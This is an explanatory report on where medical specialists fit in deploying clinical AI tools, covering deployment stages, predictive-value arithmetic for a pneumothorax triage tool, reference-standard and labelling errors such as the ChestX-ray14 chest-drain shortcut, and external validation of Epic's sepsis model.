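# Where medical specialists belong in a clinical AI deployment, and which tasks are theirs

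## The stages of a clinical AI deployment and the people involved

A clinical AI tool is a program that takes in data about a patient, most often an image, and returns information relevant to the patient's care, such as an alarm, a measurement, a risk score, or sometimes a diagnosis. The developer is the company or team that builds and maintains the tool. It trains a model on past cases, adjusting the model until its answers match the known ones. The deployer is the hospital or practice that uses the tool on its own patients. In this report, a specialist is a physician trained to do the tool's task unaided, such as a radiologist who reads X-rays and scans.

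In the United States, a developer generally needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, before it can sell such a tool. The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices held 1,614 entries after the update of 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide from a consultancy that serves the drug and device industries. Radiology was the lead review panel for 135 (75%) of the 181 decisions dated 2026, which run to 29 June. Its share was almost the same over the list's whole history to the end of 2025, at 1,094 of 1,430 authorisations (76.5%), while pathology had nine, according to the study behind GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), a press release from the lead author's company.

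These counts show which FDA panel reviewed each device, not how many hospitals use it. The FDA compiles the list by searching authorisation documents for AI-related terms, and warns that it is incomplete as a result. Pouyan Golshani, the interventional radiologist who led the study, attributes the concentration of devices in radiology partly to the field's existing infrastructure of digital images, common file standards and systems that send scans to the people who read them. His study did not test that explanation, but it is plausible and would also account for why so much of the evidence on specialists working with AI comes from radiology.

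### Seven stages

One could cut the life of a tool in many places. Seven stages are enough to keep the main decisions apart.

1. Clinical question: someone decides what the tool should detect, in which patients, and what ought to happen when it does.
2. Data and reference standard: the developer collects past cases and settles, for each one, the answer that will count as correct.
3. Developer's testing and regulatory clearance: the developer measures the trained model's errors and submits the results to a regulator.
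4. Selection and local acceptance test: the deployer chooses a product and tries it on its own cases, against criteria fixed beforehand.
5. Configuration and launch: staff connect the tool to the hospital's systems, set the threshold (the score above which the tool reports a finding) and train the users.
6. Use on patients: the outputs reach clinicians and affect care.
7. Monitoring, update and withdrawal: the deployer tracks errors, the developer issues new versions, and someone decides when to switch the tool off.

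Real deployments are less orderly than this. A hospital may run its acceptance test after a handful of users already have the tool, and a software update can return the deployment to stage 4. The stages are still worth separating because different people work on them. The developer's staff do most of the work in the first three, and several of the decisions that shape the tool are years old by the time the hospital's own specialists first see it.

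At stage 3, clearance, a public authority vouches for the device to a limited extent. According to IntuitionLabs, roughly 97% of the devices listed up to 2023 came through a route called 510(k), in which the developer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In April 2026 the FDA refused a petition to exempt some radiology software from this step, including programs that sort urgent scans from routine ones. Its reasons included variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*.

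However, a hospital cannot tell from clearance whether a device will improve its patients' outcomes. The review *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) found registered prospective trials for only 34 of the devices, and evaluations of outcomes such as death or readmission for only three. TechTarget's news report on the review, *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits*, puts the share of radiology devices with a prospective trial at 1%. A missing trial is not evidence that a tool fails, and software that only reorders a queue may not need a mortality study. But the deployer at stage 4 starts with less evidence of patient benefit than the word "cleared" suggests.

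### A tool that flags pneumothorax

Pneumothorax is air in the space between the lung and the chest wall, which lets the lung collapse. A small one may heal by itself, but a large one under pressure can kill quickly. On a chest X-ray, the sign is often only a faint line near the edge of the lung, and an X-ray that shows it can wait for hours in a queue of ordinary ones.

One example is software that scores every chest film as it arrives and flags those that score above a threshold. A tool's intended use is the developer's statement of what it does, for which patients and for which users. The intended use here is triage, so flagged films go to the top of the radiologist's list, but the radiologist still reads every film. If a hospital takes 10,000 films and 200 of them show a pneumothorax, the prevalence (the share of cases with the disease) is 2%.

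Sensitivity and specificity describe the tool itself. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the disease that the tool flags. At 90% sensitivity, it flags 180 of the 200 films with a pneumothorax and misses 20. Specificity is the share of cases without the disease that the tool does not flag. At 95% specificity, it leaves 9,310 of the 9,800 films without a pneumothorax unflagged and raises false alarms on the other 490.

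The radiologist who sees an alarm needs a different number: the chance that this alarm is right. That is the positive predictive value. There are 670 alarms in all, 180 of them correct, so the value is 180/670, or about 27%. In general:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Nearly three in four of the tool's alarms are wrong, even though its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 95%. Healthy films outnumber diseased ones by 49 to 1, so a small error rate among the healthy films produces more alarms than a high success rate among the diseased ones. The negative predictive value, the chance that an unflagged film is clear, is 9,310/9,330, or 99.8%, which is less impressive than it sounds because 98% of the films were clear to begin with. Overall accuracy is even more misleading, since the tool is right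 on 94.9% of films and a program that never raised an alarm would be right on 98%.

Prevalence does much of the work here, and it varies from one place to another. The same tool, on 10,000 films in three settings, gives:

| Prevalence | Found | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| 2% | 180 | 20 | 490 | 27% |
| 10% | 900 | 100 | 450 | 67% |

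The bottom row might be a trauma unit and the top row an outpatient clinic. A radiologist who works in both should give the same alarm very different weight. The table also makes the tool look somewhat better than it is, because it holds sensitivity and specificity constant when in practice they vary between settings. A trauma unit may see larger collapses, which are easier to detect, while films from an intensive care unit are full of tubes and skin folds.

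The harm from the errors depends on the intended use. Under triage, the 20 missed films stay in the ordinary queue, and a radiologist reads them a little later than before because the software has moved 490 films with no pneumothorax up the queue. If the hospital decided that radiologists need only read flagged films, nobody would read those 20, even though the software and its error rates would be the same.

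### How an early mistake reaches the later stages

Each stage uses correct answers defined at earlier stages, so mistakes carry forward. Suppose that the 10,000 films are the developer's test set and that 250 of them show a pneumothorax, but the people who labelled them at stage 2 overlooked 50 small ones. A model trained on similar labels learns to miss small ones too. At stage 3 it flags 180 of the 200 labelled cases and none of the other 50, and the developer reports a sensitivity of 90%. The true figure is 180/250, or 72%, and the model has missed 70 patients rather than the 20 counted. The developer can't detect this from the alarms, because there are still 670 of them, 27% are still right, and specificity barely changes.

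The hospital then runs its acceptance test. If it compares the tool with old reports by readers who overlooked the same kind of case, it again gets a figure close to 90% and chooses a threshold based on it. Once live, the tool doesn't flag the small pneumothoraces, and monitoring that checks alarms against reports shows good agreement. The hospital discovers the error only if someone re-reads the films more carefully or has better evidence, such as a CT scan of the same patient.

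Errors in testing can also carry over into later stages. If images from one patient end up in both the training set and the test set, the model has already seen some of the answers, and its reported performance can come out too high. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (Chendeb El Rai, Far and colleagues, 2026) warns that this may affect the high accuracy figures in the literature it reviews, though it did not systematically check the studies for the problem. A hospital that picks the product with the best published figure may therefore be picking the one whose test data overlapped most with its training data. The paper also describes radiology's daily work, from ordering a scan to follow-up, as a chain in which early inefficiencies can spread to later steps. Those inefficiencies cause delays and friction that people notice, whereas a wrong reference standard can go unnoticed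 because it causes no friction.

Some early mistakes are found quickly. If the hospital's network sends the tool the wrong films, or stops sending any, the problem will show up in the logs within days. Mistakes about what counts as a correct answer last longer, because the later checks use that same answer.

### Who does what

The American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM) have made the fullest attempt so far to assign the work, in the *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence*. The ACR's Council approved it at the College's annual meeting (ACR, 2026), and ACR parameters take effect on 1 October of the year of approval. The roles and definitions below come from the ACR's Resolution 13, the text put to the Council's vote. The final wording may differ in places, because the Council can amend a document when adopting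 it (ACR, *Practice Parameters and Technical Standards*). The College presents the parameter as an educational tool, not a legal standard of care.

It centres on the "qualified end-user", a licensed physician who could provide the same medical service without the AI, and who has trained on the particular tool and can judge whether its output is valid. The first half of this definition matches the specialist as defined above. Under the second half, even a radiologist with thirty years' experience does not qualify before training on the tool. The College expects these physicians to know what input the tool requires, what the FDA cleared it for, where it is weak, and how scanners, patient characteristics and disease prevalence affect its performance.

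The definition of the end-user seems to have changed during drafting. ACR's undated preview, apparently an earlier version, defines the end-user as a licensed practitioner who can interpret medical images independently. That wording might include some non-physicians, whom the resolution excludes.

The pneumothorax figures are a good argument for being strict. Someone who cannot see a pneumothorax unaided cannot tell the 180 correct alarms from the 490 false ones, and treatment may mean inserting a tube into the chest. But the people with most to gain from an alarm often fall outside the definition, such as a junior doctor at night in a hospital with no radiologist on site. For that doctor, a flag raises the chance of a pneumothorax from 2% to 27%. A 27% chance is an excellent reason to phone a radiologist, though a poor basis for inserting a chest drain. The College's rule therefore fits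 decisions about treatment better than decisions about whom to call.

Other staff have narrower tasks under the resolution:

- Medical physicists, who look after the performance of imaging equipment, verify that the images going into the tool are sound and assess what a new scanner or protocol does to its reliability.
- Informatics and IT staff provide the servers, route images to the tool and results back to the reader, and keep the system secure.
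- Data scientists help to design the local test, including how many examinations of which types it needs, and build the data feeds for monitoring.
- Technologists, who take the images, learn what the tool requires and how to deal with a poor image when the tool is part of their work.
- Manufacturers supply instructions for use and version notes, and warn customers before a new version goes live.

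The College also encourages but does not require manufacturers to share summaries of their training data, performance in subgroups of patients and the reason whenever the tool rejects an image. Administrators and lawyers are also involved, mostly in purchasing, contracts and compliance. One person may fill several roles, and a small practice can rely on a larger organisation, a regional collaborative or the vendor to fill some of them.

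A governance group sits above them and oversees the tool from selection to withdrawal. It needs at least one diagnostic imaging physician who can lead the process. The College does not expect a manufacturer to take part in discussions about its own product. A physician on the group who has asked for a tool should stand aside when the group decides on it.

Almost all of this concerns stages 4 to 7. The parameter has rules on acceptance testing, monitoring and who is responsible for the care, but almost none on who should frame the clinical question or label the films. The developer makes those choices and decides how much to tell the hospital about them.

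Within the hospital, people other than medical specialists are best placed to notice many failures. An IT technician will notice that no results have come back since Tuesday, a physicist can trace a change in the images to a new detector, and a data scientist will see that alarms have doubled since the last update. But none of them can tell from a film whether a lung has collapsed. Specialists' time is scarce, and any time a radiologist spends on server logs is taken from reading films. At which of the seven stages would a specialist's absence cause harm that nobody else would catch?

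## Defining the clinical question and the correct answer

The first two stages, deciding what a model is for and which answers it should learn, are strong candidates for specialist involvement. Both come before training, and later tests may not expose a mistake in those answers, as happened with the overlooked small pneumothoraces.

### Intended use

A useful statement of intended use specifies a decision. For example, "Moves adult chest films with a suspected pneumothorax to the top of the radiologist's list" specifies the decision, the patients and the user, so readers can work out the consequences of each kind of error. "Detects pneumothorax" is too vague because it doesn't specify what happens after an alarm. In triage, missed cases and false alarms only delay a reading, so many radiology departments could accept the example tool's 2.7 false alarms for each correct one. Few would accept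 that rate if each alarm called a surgeon to the bedside.

Missed diagnoses and false alarms are rarely equally harmful. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) gives the example of pneumonia, where a miss may delay life-saving treatment and a false alarm may lead to unnecessary antibiotics. The summary scores that researchers normally use to compare models do not reflect this difference.

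Teams can also easily match a model to the wrong use. *Evaluating AI Models for Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* compared two models on 2,000 films, half of them with a pneumothorax. One model found 57% of the cases and the other 88%, and the paper suggests that high-sensitivity models may suit triage. But only 55% of the second model's alarms were right, so it flagged about 720 of the 1,000 films without a pneumothorax. In a hospital where 2% of films show a pneumothorax, it would flag more than 7,000 of every 10,000 films, which would do very little to help a radiologist decide which to read first.

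Specialists should write the statement together with other staff. Monnaka (2026), in *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, describes how the radiology and innovation departments at a São Paulo hospital map the work together, then hold open forums with clinical staff on each step. In these forums, staff repeatedly complain about overload, fatigue, clerical tasks and manual measurements. A developer who asked only which diseases radiologists miss would not hear these complaints. Monnaka also wants the people who work at the affected step to judge what a product promises. For the pneumothorax tool, those people are radiologists, but an emergency doctor knows better than they do what happens on the ward after the phone call.

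### Reference standards, labels, reports and outcomes

The reference standard is the answer that developers and testers treat as correct. A label is the entry in the data file, such as "pneumothorax: yes". The file looks the same whether three radiologists debated that entry or a program found the word in an old report.

Radiologists write reports for the doctor who ordered the scan, so they leave out what that doctor already knows or does not need. *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (Oakden-Rayner, 2019) mentions the classic report in which the radiologist notes only that nothing has changed since the previous film. Such a report is adequate for a colleague who has the earlier one, but it is useless as a label.

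*Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026) measured how often labels from chest films disagree with labels from their reports. Two consultant radiologists in Cambridge labelled 650 films without seeing the reports or the patients' histories, and a senior radiologist settled their disagreements. The same two consultants separately labelled the 650 reports without seeing the films. Of the 794 findings marked positive on the images, 469 (59%) were negative in the reports. Of the 618 marked positive in the reports, 245 (40%) were negative on the images.

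The size of the gap depended on the finding. Fytas and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 0 when two readers agree no more often than by chance, and 1 when they always agree. For consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or pus), the consultants agreed almost perfectly on what the reports meant, at 0.94, but agreement between the reports and the images was only about 0.22. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), agreement between the reports and the images was about 0.55. Pneumothorax was too rare in the sample to analyze separately.

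These differences can change which product looks best. The model that ranked first for consolidation when scored against the image labels ranked thirteenth against the report labels. Fytas and colleagues do not call either source better, because image labels capture what is visible on the film, while reports also reflect the patient's history. A developer therefore has to choose based on the intended use. Image labels are usually the fairer test for a tool that is given only the film.

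The patient's eventual outcome is also a separate question from whether a pneumothorax is present. A patient with a large pneumothorax may recover if given a chest drain within the hour, while one with a clear film may die of something else. Outcomes depend on treatment, which depends partly on what the radiologist saw.

### Six ways to obtain a reference standard

The table compares the main methods for a set of 1,000 films.

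| Method | Specialist time | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 1,000 readings | All of that reader's slips and habits |
| Majority vote of three | 3,000 readings | Mistakes that two readers share; a lone correct reader loses |
| Adjudication: two readers, who discuss disputes until they agree | 2,000 readings plus the discussions | Mistakes that both make; deference to the senior voice |
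| Stronger test, such as CT or biopsy | Little extra if the test already exists, a great deal if not | Covers only patients who had the test; the disease may change between film and test |
| Follow-up | Some review of records, after weeks or months | Treatment alters the outcome; patients drop out |
| Language model reading old reports | An audit of perhaps a few hundred reports | Everything the reports omit or get wrong, plus the model's misreadings |

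In one variant of adjudication, used in Cambridge, a third, senior radiologist decided instead of the two readers talking it through. Fytas and colleagues then checked whether a simple rule could replace the senior radiologist. For atelectasis (partial collapse of lung tissue), the rule "positive if either reader says so" agreed with the senior radiologist's decisions at a kappa of about 0.90, and "positive only if both say so" at 0.21. The senior radiologist had usually sided with the reader who saw something. A developer could adjudicate a few hundred films, find the rule that fits, and apply it to the rest without further adjudication, but nobody could have known beforehand which rule would fit.

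A stronger test is often the best way to establish the correct answer for pneumothorax. In a patient who lies flat, the air tends to collect at the front of the chest, where a film may not show the usual line, so adding readers of the same film does not help much. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026) used CT to determine the correct answer for such patients, with 114 sides of the chest that had a pneumothorax and 340 that did not. The drawback is that patients who had a CT are probably sicker than those who had only a film, since doctors order CT for a reason, so the software's results on them may not reflect how it would perform on the ordinary queue.

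### Labels from language models

Machine reading of reports is the only way to label hundreds of thousands of films at a reasonable cost. Older programs relied on keyword rules and often mishandled negation. Rafferty and Rajan show a report that one such program labelled as pneumonia, although it concludes "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia".

Language models are much better at this. *Who labels best?* (Fink, Bischoff and colleagues, 2026) compared them with eight radiologists, five of them still in training, on 2,923 CT reports about pulmonary embolism (a clot in the arteries of the lung). The strongest system applied fixed rules first and used a language model only for the entries that the rules could not handle. It scored 0.99 on F1, a measure that combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, against 0.92 for the radiologists. It also cut the work from 32.2 hours to 1.0.

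The result is less of a defeat for radiologists than it sounds. On plain accuracy, the combined system scored 99.8% and the radiologists 99.5%. The task was to copy the contents of templated reports into a form, and the reference standant was the report text, so nobody looked at a scan. For about 98% of the entries, the reference answer was the rule program's own output, which the combined system passed on unchanged, so it could lose marks only on the rest. An audit of 400 of the entries answered by the rule program found no mistakes, which suggests that the reference was sound, but the comparison is still biased towards the combined system.

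*Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026) describes a more promising use of specialists' time. The researchers had GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, relabel 24,434 chest CT reports from a public dataset, and its labels matched the existing ones 96.4% of the time. In a sample of the disagreements, radiologist review supported the model's label in 72 of 97 general cases and in 91 of 99 cases about enlarged lymph nodes. Starting from the disagreements let the radiologist focus on the labels most likely to be wrong. But the review did not support the model's label in about a quarter of the general cases, so replacing every old label with the model's would have introduced new errors.

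Using several language models does not remove the need for that review. In *Med-AR* (2026), different models labelled the same chest X-ray reports and agreed with a kappa of about 0.83. The models agreed on a negative label for about 98% of report-label pairs, so raw agreement would have been nearly perfect even if they had disagreed on all the rest. The paper warns that the models may make the same errors, which measuring their agreement would not detect.

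Better extraction also cannot fix the reports themselves. In the Cambridge study, radiologists labelled the reports by hand, and 59% of the findings they had marked on the images were still labelled negative, so a flawless language model would have labelled them negative too.

### What a flawed standard does to a perfect model

Suppose 100 of 1,000 chest X-rays show a pneumothorax. The reference standard comes from one radiologist, who reads with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity.

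| | Reader marks positive | Reader marks negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No pneumothorax | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

A perfect model would flag the 100 true cases and nothing else. It would flag 90 of the reader's 108 positives, so the tester would report a sensitivity of 83%. The 18 "misses" are healthy films that the reader wrongly marked positive. The tester would also count 10 false alarms, which are real pneumothoraces that the reader overlooked. A model that had learned to copy the reader, mistakes included, would score 100%, so a developer who went by the score would reject the perfect model.

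The perfect model's apparent sensitivity equals the reader's positive predictive value, so it falls as prevalence falls. At 2% prevalence, 10,000 films include 200 true cases. The reader marks 180 of these as positive, along with 196 of the other 9,800 films, so the perfect model's apparent sensitivity is 180/376, or 48%.

A majority vote of three readers is much more accurate than a single reader if their errors are independent. If each reader has sensitivity s, the chance that at least two of the three spot a given case is s³ + 3s²(1 − s), which is 97.2% for s = 0.9. The same formula raises specificity from 98% to 99.9%. At 2% prevalence, the perfect model's measured sensitivity would then rise from 48% to about 94%. The true gain is smaller because real readers' errors are not independent, since a faint line is hard for every reader to see.

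In the previous section, a flawed standard made the tool look better than it was, because the tool and the labellers both tended to miss small pneumothoraces. Here the standard makes the model look worse than it is, because the model is marked wrong when it does not repeat the reader's errors. A developer cannot tell from the score alone which of these has happened.

### The chest drains

In 2017 a team at the US National Institutes of Health released ChestX-ray14, a set of 112,120 chest X-rays with labels that a program had extracted from the reports. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, later looked at the X-rays and found that 80% of those labelled as pneumothorax showed a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition, and often the lung no longer looked collapsed. The labels were right for 90% of the pneumothorax X-rays he checked, but for only 60% of those without a drain.

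In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues then tested a model trained on this set. They measured the AUC, the chance that the model gives a random positive film a higher score than a random negative one. The AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The model had apparently learned to detect the drain, which is a treatment. It did worse on untreated patients, whom a triage tool is meant to find.

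A radiologist could have caught this at this stage by opening ten of the positive films at random. About eight would have shown a chest drain, and the radiologist would have known that a patient with a drain does not need an alarm. The label was correct, in that a patient under treatment for a pneumothorax does have one, but it did not fit the intended use. That is hard to notice without knowing what the drain is for.

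Having a specialist on the team does not guarantee that such problems will be noticed, however. *CheXpert* (2019) introduced another large public set, for which a radiologist read 1,000 reports before the team settled on its 14 labels. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found signs that pneumothorax models relied on drains in this set too, and traced much of a performance gap between men and women to the uneven distribution of drains between them. The radiologist had been checking whether a program could extract the findings from the text, and it is hard to tell from reports what dominates the images.

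Once someone has named the problem, other people can do much of the work. For *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), two data science students with no experience of medical imaging taught themselves to recognise drains and labelled CheXpert films until they had 300 pneumothorax cases with a drain. Software can also help with the search. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used a simple clustering program to group the pneumothorax films by how the model represented them. Drains appeared on 84% of the films in the group with few errors and on 17% in the group with many. But somebody still had to compare the two groups to see what separated them.

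Developers have since learned from the case. The makers of the tool in *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* also trained it on hand-labelled films of patients lying down, which made it less likely to mistake drains for pneumothorax. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) repeats its main ChestX-ray14 result on a set in which a radiologist outlined every pneumothorax.

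### Cost of care as a proxy for illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examines a commercial risk score that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex conditions. The developer had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care, assuming that sicker patients cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

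Two people with equally severe heart failure can have very different healthcare costs. One sees a cardiologist every month and costs $12,000 a year. The other cannot get time off work, sees no one and costs $2,000. Even if a model predicted both figures exactly, extra help allocated by predicted cost would go to the person who already has a cardiologist.

It is less clear that a specialist would have caught this fault. No single record contains a mistake, so a physician checking bills one by one would have found nothing wrong. The researchers found the fault statistically, by comparing scores with measures of illness across racial groups. A family doctor whose patients skip appointments they can't afford might well have objected to using cost as the target, but only if asked what the score should predict, not if asked to check the data.

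### Who should own the definition

In both cases the mistake was in choosing what to predict, and more data of the same kind would not have fixed it. This is the main argument for giving specialists the final say over the intended use and the reference standard, while developers keep control of data collection and training. Engineers can usually use measurements to detect their own mistakes, such as corrupted files or a model that fails to learn. Those measurements don't reveal a badly chosen answer, so noticing one takes someone who knows the clinical decision.

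The available evidence suggests that developers do not usually work this way. *Radiologists in the loop* (Scheek, Rezazade Mehrizi and Ranschaert, 2021) draws on 17 interviews at eight companies and identifies nine roles for radiologists.

| Step | Role | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical question | Suggests problems | 4 |
| | Advises on the problem and the approach | 3 |
| | Makes the decisions about the problem | 1 |
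| Data | Finds data and helps to obtain it | 2 |
| Labels | Labels cases | 3 |
| | Checks other people's labels | 2 |
| Training | Comments on the model's results | 3 |
| Testing | Tests the finished tool | 6 |
| | Conducts research on its performance | 1 |

Of the eight companies that Scheek and colleagues chose for variety, six had radiologists test the tool, and one let them decide what problem it should solve. These counts are five years old and don't show how common either practice is across the industry. Still, a radiologist who is involved only in testing will probably test the tool against a standard that someone else chose.

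Ownership need not take much of a specialist's time. For the pneumothorax tool, a radiologist would decide whether a drained lung counts, how small a pocket of air matters, how to label "possible pneumothorax", and whether the correct answer comes from the film or a CT scan. The radiologist would then look at a sample of films from every category before training starts. Oakden-Rayner's check of ChestX-ray14 covered 700 films, about 0.6% of the set. Trained non-specialists can do most of the labelling while radiologists check it and decide the hard cases, as some of the smaller companies in Scheek and colleagues' study already did.

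Specialists can own a definition even when they disagree on it. The Cambridge consultants' kappa for atelectasis on the images was 0.15, barely above chance. The senior radiologist who reviewed the disputes attributed many of them to missing patient histories and to overlapping terms such as "opacity" and "consolidation", so a better definition could resolve some of them by supplying the history or merging the terms. The remaining disagreement is real uncertainty, and Rafferty and Rajan recommend recording it instead of forcing every film into yes or no. If trained readers still can't agree, the developer should find a stronger test or drop the finding, and only a comparison between specialists would show that this is necessary. Disagreement is, however, a reason not to rely on a single hospital. All the readers in the Cambridge study came from one institution, and Fytas and colleagues acknowledge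 that the labels may reflect its conventions.

Recorded outcomes, such as a death or a biopsy result, do not make specialists' opinions unnecessary, because someone still has to choose which outcome matters and allow for the effect of treatment. Where a firm test exists, it should overrule opinion, and a radiologist who insists on a film reading against a clear CT is wrong. But an outcome can be recorded accurately and still be the wrong one to use, as cost of care was. If a developer labelled films by whether the patient came to harm, every pneumothorax that a doctor drained in time would count as harmless, and the model would be trained to miss the cases in which an early alarm does the most good.

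## Testing by the developer, testing at the hospital, and the choice of threshold

Once a developer has decided what counts as a correct answer, someone has to test how often the tool gives it. People call almost any such test "validation", so a hospital learns very little from hearing that a tool is "validated" unless it also knows who ran the test and on whose patients. The word can refer to at least six activities.

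### Six kinds of validation

| Kind | Who usually runs it | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal test | The developer, on cases it held back from training | Whether the model learned more than its training cases | Performance on other hospitals' scanners and patients |
| External validation | Outside researchers, or the developer with partner hospitals | Whether performance holds up in places that supplied no training data | Performance at the next hospital |
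| Regulator's review | A public authority, mostly from the developer's own results | Whether the device meets the legal standard for sale | Local performance and, usually, patient benefit |
| Local acceptance test | The deployer, on its own cases | Whether this version meets the hospital's criteria | Rare failures and effects on patients |
| Silent trial | The deployer, on live cases with the outputs hidden | Whether the live connection works and how many alarms would arrive | How clinicians will respond to the alarms |
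| Trial of patient benefit | Researchers, usually across several hospitals | Whether patients do better with the tool than without it | Whether a later version will do the same |

A tester needs data, skill and independence, and few organisations have all three. The developer has plenty of data and skilled staff, but it wants to sell the product. The regulator is independent, but it mostly relies on the developer's data. A hospital has the most relevant patients and no product to sell (unless it built the tool itself), but it may not employ anyone who can design a test. University researchers come closest to having all three, though they often publish long after hospitals have started using the tool.

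Strict external validation is uncommon even in research. Yapıcı (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, reviewed studies of AI for joint replacement and counted those that tested a frozen model, meaning one not adjusted to the new data, on cases from elsewhere. Only 27 of 150 publications did, and 12 of those 27 concerned a single commercial planning program. Eight of the 150 described a different kind of test as external validation. Of 172 publications that Yapıcı checked for observed benefits to patients or workflow, eight reported any. These are research papers from one surgical field, so they don't show how well developers test the products they sell. But the review described earlier found that the evidence on cleared devices is thin too.

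Trials of patient benefit are scarce partly because they must be very large. Suppose 5% of patients with a pneumothorax come to serious harm and faster reading would cut this to 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a trial would need about 6,700 patients with a pneumothorax in each arm. At 2% prevalence, that means about 670,000 films, far more than any single hospital could provide. A trial that measured the time from X-ray to treatment would need far fewer patients, and time is a reasonable outcome for a triage tool because it is the only thing the software can change directly.

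### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known example of a tool that did worse when outsiders tested it is a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released the model in 2018. Hundreds of US hospitals were using it when researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation.

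*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. It excluded stays eligible for a live alert, so the alerts could not have influenced the care being studied. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (7%). The AUC was 0.63, while Epic's own documents reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At the threshold Michigan had adopted, which was within the range Epic suggested, sensitivity was 33%, specificity 83% and positive predictive value 12%. The model would have raised an alert in about 6,900 stays, of which about 840 involved sepsis, and missed about 1,700 other stays with sepsis.

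One of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis, based on billing codes, which he considered imprecise (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). A later silent trial suggests how much the definition can matter. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version of Epic's model on 198,494 hospital encounters at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. The software stored a new score every 15 minutes but did not show it to clinicians. For the same patients and scores, the AUC was 0.94 under the definition used for US hospital quality reporting, 0.89 under the one most common in research, and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance.

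Performance also varies between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that the AUC of the first version of Epic's sepsis model ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83 across external validations. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

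Epic released the second version in 2022. Unlike the original, this version lets customers fine-tune the model on data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The researchers compared the sites using the score threshold that gave 60% sensitivity at each one.

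| Health system | AUC | Score that gives 60% sensitivity | Specificity | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site and every threshold, and its AUC was in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86, so the poor results of 2021 no longer describe the current product. But if Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases, and it could not tell from Emory's results how many fewer. Because all four health systems had fine-tuned the model, the study is closer to a test of four related models than of one. Another hospital would have to test its own fine-tuned version.

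The figures also somewhat overstate the model's performance. On Epic's advice, the researchers disregarded scores from the first hour of a visit when no blood count was available, and excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour without one. At Michigan this removed 30% of the patients with sepsis, so a sensitivity of 60% among the rest is equivalent to detecting about 42% of all patients with sepsis. No software has much time to warn about a patient who meets the criteria within an hour of arriving, though.

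A harder problem is that clinicians at all four systems could already see the new alerts. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the study's definition of sepsis. Some alerts may therefore count as correct only because a doctor responded to them. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after launch, which is reassuring. Ideally, the researchers would have run both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts. The best argument for running a silent trial before launch, as Dutta and colleagues did, is that afterwards it may be too late to get a measurement that the alerts have not influenced.

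A silent trial can also show whether a tool's scores add to what clinicians already suspect. When Dutta and colleagues counted only the scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis, the AUC under the research definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75. It did not fall when they used the first order for cultures or antibiotics as the cut-off, so the answer depends on which order is treated as the first sign of suspicion. A silent trial cannot show whether a nurse who saw the score would have acted sooner. Neither of the 2026 studies measured whether patients did better, so the model's effect on deaths is still unknown.

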